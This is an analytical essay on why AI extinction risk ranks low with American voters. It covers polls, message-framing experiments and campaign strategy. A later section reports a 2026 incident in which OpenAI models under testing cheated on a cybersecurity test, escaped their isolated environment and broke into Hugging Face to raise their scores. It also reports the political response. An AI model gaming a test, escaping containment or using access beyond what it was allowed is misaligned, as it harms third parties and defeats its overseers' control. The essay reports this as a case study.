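Jain, *The Argument*'s director of political data, and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. Jain compares this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls showed that the move would be unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison shows that opinion can harden quickly, though abortion was a far more familiar subject than AI.

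The 2023 figures fit this explanation. Of the 22% of adults who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, about three-fifths did not think it that likely within 10. And 72% of all adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry because people who tell a pollster they are "concerned" about extinction do not necessarily worry about it from day to day.

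People also see AI as more of a problem for society than for themselves, as Eom and colleagues found. In the survey that Travis M. describes, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. This explains less of AI's low rank than it might seem to, because Gallup's open question is about the country and should pick up worries about society. The timing of the danger matters more to the ranking, because Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", and someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 can answer honestly without mentioning it.

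Perhaps people would feel more urgency if they expected AI to improve quickly. In 2023, 67% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. But "ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred, so this belief gives them little reason to act this year. Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people more alarmed either. Travis M. found no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, describes a "night and day" gap in which AI experts are far more optimistic than the public.

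### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction fail for reasons rooted in human psychology. They propose three barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die become defensive and cling to their existing view of the world. They may then play down or reject the message that reminded them.
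- **Underestimating exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year grows from 1 to 2 in the first year and to 1,024 in ten. A person who expects the first year's gain to repeat would predict 11. Even highly educated people make this mistake, so they may think powerful AI is much further off than it is.
- **Lacking personal reference points.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films have taught audiences to associate the idea with killer robots and heroes.

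All three are well-known findings from other fields. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether people who avoid thinking about death, or who misjudge exponential growth, rank AI lower than others do. Their most direct evidence is internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent researchers and executives signed a public warning in 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. That pattern suggests people respond to harms they can picture, but it doesn't show which barriers are responsible.

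Nuclear weapons offer a partial test of these barriers. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, raised public concern even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences had reference points, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This reply supports the third barrier, the lack of reference points. But it weakens the first, the avoidance of thoughts about death, since a film about nuclear war must remind viewers of death at least as strongly as a warning about AI does. Avoidance is also a better explanation for why people might reject the idea of extinction than for why the 27% accept it and then rank other issues higher. The second barrier fits the 27% more easily, because they could believe in the danger and still misjudge when it will arrive.

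### Feeling powerless

People may also give little thought to a danger they cannot affect. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. Even when focus groups discussed jobs, which worried them a great deal, people rarely connected the issue to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

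In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. One explanation it offered is that people feel some control over ordinary harms such as losing a job, so they keep thinking about how to adapt. But "more harm than good" covers every possible complaint about AI, so it would probably predict worry better even if that explanation is wrong.

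Powerlessness explains inaction better than it explains low priority. Naming a problem to an interviewer takes little effort, and Americans readily name problems they can do little about on their own, such as the government, the most common answer to Gallup's open question.

### More urgent problems

The simplest explanation is that people have limited attention and other problems are costing them money now. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had led its list of issues for four years before reaching that new high in October. The United States was also at war with Iran. Enhanced subsidies for health insurance had expired at the end of 2025, and EconoTimes cites an estimate that subsidised customers would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan. Someone facing that increase can believe AI is dangerous and still vote on health costs.

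Extinction also competes with other fears about AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026), one of the leading AI companies, found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% nationally. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest in the survey by Travis M., clearly ahead of superintelligence. Polls may record some of this worry as concern about the economy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. If Gallup had polled him, he might well have said "jobs". Few people like him can be in that category, since only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, but there could be more among the 11% who said "the economy in general".

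Most people rate AI as important when they don't have to choose between it and other issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But only 35% choose AI when asked which issues matter most to their vote, 6% when they may pick only two, and 1% when they have to think of the issue themselves. The questions differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if most people care about AI and care more about other things.

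Competition from other issues helps explain why AI ranks low overall, but it explains less well why people who expect extinction rank AI about the same as everyone else does. Someone who was sure that AI would kill their family within ten years would presumably rank it above inflation, so most of the 27% are probably unsure or thinking of a more distant future. Their priorities could change quickly if the danger seemed closer, but Yank-Jacobs fears that this would take a crisis.

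Data centres are already being built near voters. In an October Gallup poll reported by EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 50% for the economy. That is high for such a new issue, though much of the concern may have little to do with AI itself.

In April, few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters in November. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. A legislator who relied on their advice would have had little reason to fear losing votes over AI.

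## Which messages change minds, and which move people to act?

Campaigners who want voters to care more about AI have to choose a frame, the aspect of the issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or human extinction. Two experiments have compared extinction with everyday harms as a reason to act, and extinction came last in both. Yet people who read or hear the argument that AI could kill everyone often become more worried. So a frame can change minds without moving people to act, and campaigners disagree about what that means for their messages.

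### Do warnings about extinction change minds?

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about the harms AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi were testing a common complaint about the extinction frame, that it distracts people from those present harms. They ran three online experiments, with plans registered in advance, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. Even after reading the catastrophe headlines, people remained much more worried about present harms.

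People do not seem to worry less about other dangers when they worry more about one. That removes one reason to avoid talking about extinction, at least with the general public. But editors and legislators have limited time for AI, so discussion of extinction might still displace discussion of other harms in newspapers and parliaments. An experiment with headlines cannot test that.

Longer texts can change broader views of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms affects what people think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 of their 815 American participants a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear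 weapons.

These readers came away less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if views had changed with how likely they would be if views had not. The data favoured a change by 147,324 to 1 for AI's effect on society and by 37 to 1 for safety testing. They favoured no change by 7 to 1 on whether AI would replace human workers.

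The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the opinion one would expect such a packet to affect most. This may be partly because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, so any difference between the statements could have hidden a change in opinion. They also changed the statements about safety testing, which makes that result less reliable than the one for society.

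Hearing the argument in person can also change people's estimates of the danger. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues against building superintelligence. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

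Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The share of participants who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%.

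This was an unusual audience, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, since he was one of the two people running the survey. The event is decent evidence that newcomers who are willing to listen for an hour can be persuaded, but most voters will never spend an hour on the subject. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone planned to do anything about the danger.

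### How best-worst scaling ranks messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which might lead to action. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random.

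This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose 100 people all see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score (most minus least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 8 | +27 |
| Weapons | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −42 |

If these people had rated each message from 1 to 7 instead, many might have given all four a 6, and some would have rated everything higher than others did. Having to choose avoids both problems. It is also efficient, because a person's two choices show which message ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the two in the middle.

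But the scores are purely relative and always add up to zero, so some message has to come out negative even if all four would move people to act. The table would also look the same if none of the messages would move anyone to act.

In the real test, jobs scored highest and children came second. The three messages about children were also the most consistent, so that theme seems to depend least on wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The low score for mental health came largely from one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and the theme averaged zero without it.

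The message about weapons did better than the one about extinction, even though weapons too could kill enormous numbers of people. That is hard to explain if people simply turn away from mass death, as one of the psychological barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues propose would suggest. People may find a catastrophe more compelling when they can picture how it would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that worries about global security at the time raised the score.

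An average score can also hide a message that works very well on a few people. In the invented example, eight people in 100 like the extinction message best. A politician seeking votes would be foolish to lead with it, but a group seeking volunteers might do well with a message that inspires eight people, even if it bores fifty. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act, and they consider themselves unusual in this.

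### A compelling message may not persuade anyone

People are poor judges of what will change their own minds. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) contains a clear example, although it tested arguments in favour of AI. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, randomly divided 2,004 British adults into six groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different argument of about 150 words. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

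| Argument | Found it believable | Found it relevant | Supported more use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | – | – | 45% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 56% | 42% | 48% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 43% | 36% | 46% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 63% | 60% | 45% |

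The safety argument was the most relevant and among the most believable, yet people who read it were no more supportive than people who had read no argument. They may have agreed that AI can be safe and still seen no reason to want more of it. A best-worst test might well have ranked this argument near the top. Teneo could measure persuasion directly because it asked people for their opinions without mentioning the argument again, then compared their answers with those of people who had not read one.

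Teneo concludes that only the public-services argument really changed minds, which is a stronger claim than its trial supports. With about 330 people in each group, the 11-point rise for public services is very unlikely to be chance. But the difference between the public-services and everyday-life arguments, 56% against 52%, could easily be chance, so the trial does not establish that one works and the other fails. Teneo also concludes that people who liked the public-services argument focused on practical improvements to the National Health Service, such as shorter waits and less paperwork for staff.

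People may also misjudge which messages would make them act. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, of advertisements that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, urgent instructions paired with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response. So Americans who call a message about jobs compelling may not act on it.

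A message can encourage easy actions, such as clicking on an advertisement, without encouraging harder ones, such as going to a meeting. In a climate experiment across 63 countries, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, gloomy messages made people 12% more likely to share climate information on social media. None of the messages tested increased people's efforts to get trees planted, and some reduced them.

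### Anger and action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought funding on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. In its proposal, the group described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It proposed to test how reading about different harms from AI affects both what people intend to do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition.

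The resulting trial, from March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI's harms, and Social Change Lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests that the index is relative to the highest-scoring harm, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes seconds when the petition is already on the screen, but participants in most surveys are asked to do even less.

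Two British samples from early 2026 ranked the harms in almost opposite orders, depending on whether the researchers asked about worry or action. Teneo asked its participants to choose AI's most important drawback from a list of six:

| Harm | Chose it as AI's most important drawback (Teneo) | Willingness to act (Social Change Lab's index) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental or resource costs | 6% | 100 |
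| Job losses | 15% | 58 |
| Unpredictable, possibly irreversible harm / extinction | 24% | 14 |

The last row combines two different ideas, since irreversible harm need not mean extinction, but the contrast is still large. It fits the suggestion that people act on different harms from the ones they worry about, perhaps because they can try to stop a data centre.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others, particularly those they feel responsible for. The organisation had already named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a movement, in NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025). The finding about anger is weaker evidence than the ranking of harms, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not how angry they get. People who anger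 easily about politics may also be more likely to sign petitions.

The threat of extinction may produce fear more readily than anger. People can easily blame a company that raises their town's electricity bills and demand that it stop, but it is much harder to be angry with a future AI system. Campaigners could instead direct anger at the companies building it, by presenting extinction as a risk those companies are taking with other people's lives. Neither ranking shows how well that message would work.

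Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, so their ranking does not contradict Social Change Lab's. Messages about jobs beat messages about extinction in both studies, despite the different countries and methods. It is less certain that an environmental message would come top in the United States, but concern about AI's environmental effects is growing there. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) also reports public support for regulating data centres.

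Environmental messages can also change policy views. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI adoption. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. But people who want to regulate AI because it uses too much electricity may still accept a superintelligence that is energy-efficient.

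### Start with everyday harms, or say "extinction" plainly?

That possibility is at the centre of a dispute over strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with harms that people already recognise and build from there. They argue that lobbyists have most of the influence over policy while AI ranks low with voters. Messages about jobs and children can make it rank higher, and legislators will then want to be seen to act. The laws they might pass in response to, say, suicides linked to chatbots include mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with catastrophic risks. Once a regulator exists and has staff who understand AI, a later government can extend its powers.

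Their precedent is environmental policy, where campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually merged into a single cause. They call this a guide to thinking rather than a prediction, and they admit that public pressure could produce only age limits on chatbots or symbolic bans. Such measures might satisfy the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with dangerous systems. Companies could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

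Other groups emphasise everyday harms for their own sake. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* argues for presenting AI as an issue that affects people's material lives, with technology companies' growing power as the main concern. Such groups would be natural allies in a campaign about jobs but would have no particular reason to stay for a later one about loss of control.

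The opposing view is that people who fear extinction should say so. Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker does not seem embarrassed by it. Another reason for candour is that policies won on other grounds may not address the danger. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems. Job losses could justify retraining or a tax on automation, and harm to children could justify age checks, but neither would justify such a halt. A campaign that wants one eventually has to persuade people that the risk of extinction makes it necessary.

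A comment on Transformer, a publication about AI, similarly objects to treating the issues as one. Loss of control is not a more extreme form of job loss, because an AI system could take millions of jobs while doing exactly what its operators want.

The other reason for candour is trust. A campaigner who talks about children in public and extinction in private gives opponents an easy way to discredit the campaign. This seems right, but it is an argument only against concealment. Someone who sincerely worries about both can talk about both, and if Hoes and Gilardi are right, the message about extinction will not cancel the one about children. None of the experiments measured whether mentioning extinction makes voters trust a campaigner more or less.

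The overlap between the policies matters more to this dispute than any ranking of messages. A law that lets a regulator block the release of an unsafe product would be useful against both chatbots that encourage suicide and systems that evade human control, though the tests would differ. A ban on a local data centre would do much less for safety if the developer could build it in the next county. So "everyday harms" is too broad a category for choosing a strategy. Concern about children leads fairly naturally to testing and liability, while concern about electricity, the message that performed best in Britain, may lead only to measures that make electricity cheaper.

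Nobody has tested whether people recruited with a message about jobs or children will later support a rule aimed only at loss of control, yet the everyday-harm strategy depends most on this step. An experiment could give some people such a message and others none, then ask both groups weeks later to support the rule. If the first group was no more supportive than the second, the case for the strategy would be much weaker. Until someone runs this experiment, that case relies heavily on the environmental precedent.

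The case for candour has a gap too, because persuading people of a danger has not yet produced many activists. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a protest of 300 people in London as the largest on AI safety to date. PauseAI, which organises openly around the risk of extinction, argues that a movement must already be in place when a sudden opportunity for political change arrives. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports that argument, and a few hundred committed people might be enough to have a bill ready, though not enough to frighten legislators.

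Legislators may need a different message from voters. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns politicians about extinction directly, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back safety measures. When Teneo asked 102 members of parliament which argument against AI would most persuade MPs, 29% chose unpredictable and possibly irreversible harm, and only 8% chose electricity use. A campaign could therefore discuss extinction with legislators and the environment with voters, as long as it would be comfortable with each group hearing what it told the other.

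Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (59% agreed). The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. Better arguments about superintelligence might not win these people over, because they were not necessarily disputing the danger.

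In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues against both kinds of campaign. He warns that safety advocates who create a popular movement will not be able to control it, and that it will make the policy debate worse. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him about a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety, but think a broader one is necessary. Leicht's warning applies at least as well to a broader movement, because people who join out of anger about jobs or water will have their own demands, which organisers may find hard to steer towards safety.

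### Could the warning help the companies?

The warning that "superintelligence is coming" is also something an AI company might tell its investors. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. The claim that AI will soon outperform everyone at everything may leave a voter unmoved but persuade an investor to invest.

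Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it and had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside the mainstream. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he was well placed to judge Yudkowsky's influence.

The objection probably mattered more then than it does now. Investors in 2026 can look at AI companies' products and revenue, and the companies advertise their own ambitions, so investors learn little from a campaigner's warning. None of the experiments included investors, so the size of any remaining effect is unknown.

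Some evidence from ordinary readers counts against the objection. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike descriptions of AI, which critics accuse of fuelling hype, barely affected participants' views. Readers of the doomsday packet, which said that AI might become immensely powerful and that this would be dangerous, thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards. A message that mentions only the power could work differently. The effect on officials is harder to predict, because a government that believes superintelligence is coming might decide to slow it down or to build it first.

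## Do alarming incidents change opinion and policy?

An alarming incident can help persuade the public, as a campaign does, because people no longer have to imagine the danger. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Senators opened an investigation, held a hearing and proposed several bills, but Congress had passed none of them by the start of October. National polls show little sign that the incident changed what Americans think of AI, and many people may never have heard of it.

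### How a disaster leads to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), building on Kingdon's work. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. People who already wanted change then use the event as evidence that current policy has failed, and their opponents have to defend that policy in public.

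Birkland wrote "potential" because many such events change little. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had most of the conditions that help an event change policy. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and television viewers saw oil-covered birds and otters. It was clear who owned the ship. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, so drafts of a law already existed, and environmental groups were ready to push for one. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months after the spill.

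Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that a disaster's effect on policy depends heavily on advocates. Earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance disaster preparedness policy, which he attributed to the seismologists and engineers who pressed for it after each earthquake. No comparable group did so after hurricanes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They escaped what OpenAI had called a "highly isolated environment", reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to find material that would raise their scores. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about, though the immediate damage was limited.

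The public learned about the attack in stages. According to Fortune (2026), it peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published a 23-page report about a week later (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI published its own technical report in late August.

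An AI company can often keep an incident to itself, whereas an oil company can't hide a spill on this scale. Booth reports that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, so the law did not oblige OpenAI to disclose this one. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but lobbying by OpenAI and others then weakened it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". The July attack was much harder to keep quiet because it had a victim outside OpenAI.

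The press covered the incident quickly and reported doubts from the start. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares called the attack a warning shot and said heeding it would probably require global cooperation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that a story about dangerous models also helps OpenAI raise money, since investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Others noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising.

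### The response in Washington

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was "monitoring" the incident by 23 July. President Trump had already signed an executive order in June allowing the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, so the order cannot have been a response to the incident.

The first bill appeared within days. АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a short item from a Russian news agency, describes a bipartisan proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI models that were out of control. The triggers would include at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in economic damage. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and might not have caused that much damage.

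Seven weeks later, on 10 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

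The senators appeared to be responding to a resignation as well as to the July attack. Two days before Hawley's announcement, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly quit, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

At the end of September the executive branch and Congress took different approaches. Trump and the Speaker of the House met AI executives on 29 September, and the executives signed safety commitments. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called them "morally binding", which means no court can enforce them. A legal group sued OpenAI in California the same day, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, and held a hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. OpenAI's chief executive,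 Sam Altman, declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

The incident had some of the same advantages as the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Blame was fairly clear, since OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. Blame is harder to establish in court because, as the law professor Paul Ohm told the senators, legislators wrote criminal hacking laws with human offenders in mind, and those laws usually require proof of intent.

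Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also had a bill ready, first introduced in 2025, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Most of the witnesses were experts who wanted stricter rules. But the attack produced no equivalent of the oil-covered birds, and the companies that a new law would regulate had far better access to Congress than a typical advocate has. The oil-spill law took seventeen months to pass, so ten weeks after the attack was too early to conclude that it would not lead to a law.

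### Did opinion move?

The best way to detect an effect is to compare answers to the same question before and after the incident. Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

The large rise in concern came between the polls by Quinnipiac University (2025) and Quinnipiac University (2026), months before the attack. Measured concern fell slightly afterwards. Two polls of 1,500 people each can differ by three or four points through chance alone, so concern may have risen slightly after the attack, but a large rise is unlikely.

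The question is not ideal for the purpose, because someone could find the attack terrifying and still expect AI to be useful in daily life. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll also asked about threats to human survival and about AI agents acting on their own. Those topics are much closer to what happened in July, but Quinnipiac published no earlier results for comparison.

Other polls also make it hard to tell whether incidents changed opinion. KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that in October 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking of secure systems, more than the 65% who feared large job losses. That is suggestive, since job loss usually ranks near the top of such lists, but the report gives no figure from before July. The majorities that CBS News and Ortutay and Sanders reported in the autumn also lack an earlier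 figure. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI, but it compared one year with another, and much else happened in between.

Distrust of AI was growing anyway. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Another increase in an autumn poll would not by itself show that an incident had changed opinion, because it could be a continuation of this trend.

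A third round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey could be more informative than any of these. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the centre interviews the same people again, it can count how many changed their minds and compare that with the ordinary change between the first two rounds.

The incident doesn't seem to have raised AI's salience much either. In Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem, the share of respondents naming computers and technology rose slightly in August, but only back to its April level.

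### What happened when people heard the story

Most people may not have noticed the incidents. Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show which passages worked. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard about Hugging Face beforehand, and that many were horrified when they did.

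Both scripts argued for safety rules. They began with familiar complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks and specific policies. To argue that catastrophe should be taken seriously, the July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer thought talk of catastrophic risks sounded like fearmongering.

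OpenAI had disclosed the attack a week before the first round, so this compared a script that left the story out with one that told it, rather than opinion before and after the incident. Telling the story seems to have caused the difference in results. This would also explain why the polls barely moved. If 30% of Americans heard about the attack and one in ten of them changed their minds (both numbers are invented), the national figure would shift by three points, which a single pair of polls could easily miss.

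The evidence is thin, though. Engagious does not publish the group sizes or dial scores. Focus groups usually have about ten members, so each round probably involved a few dozen people, too few to represent the country. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The dials also recorded only what people felt during the script, so they don't show what people would think a month later. A larger trial could show the story to a random half of a national sample and question everyone again after several weeks.

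In the first round, participants supported all six of the policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This limits how much support an incident can add. The Hugging Face story made the danger more believable to people who already supported the policies. It may do more to make the issue salient, or to build support for policies that make sense only if the danger is real, such as a pause, but Engagious did not report on either.

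Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### When an incident changes little, or makes things worse

Public attention to a problem tends to fade even when the problem remains unsolved. In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, feels sure that it can be solved, learns how much people would have to give up to solve it, and turns to a newer issue. On this account, advocates have to get a law passed before people start weighing those sacrifices.

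COVID-19, a highly visible disaster that killed more than a million Americans, is a discouraging precedent. Congress never provided most of the roughly $65 billion that the White House proposed in September 2021 to prepare for future pandemics. A 2022 law set up a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration had left it almost without staff. At least 26 states had passed laws weakening public-health powers by September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News.

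Birkland's theory is consistent with this, because Americans never agreed on whom to blame. Some blamed China and others blamed the president, their governor or health officials, largely along party lines. As Zaller would have predicted, people who followed the news closely heard their own party's version. Nobody disputes who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and in September both parties were still demanding answers from the culprit. That agreement may not last, since Hawley is already at odds with most Republicans and with the White House.

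An incident can also strengthen the case for going faster. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at the September hearing, the Republican Joni Ernst argued that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". The Democrat Gary Peters felt caught between the dangers of unrestrained AI agents and of falling behind China. His colleague Ruben Gallego doubted Ernst's premise, arguing that a government that restricts the internet as severely as China's does is unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

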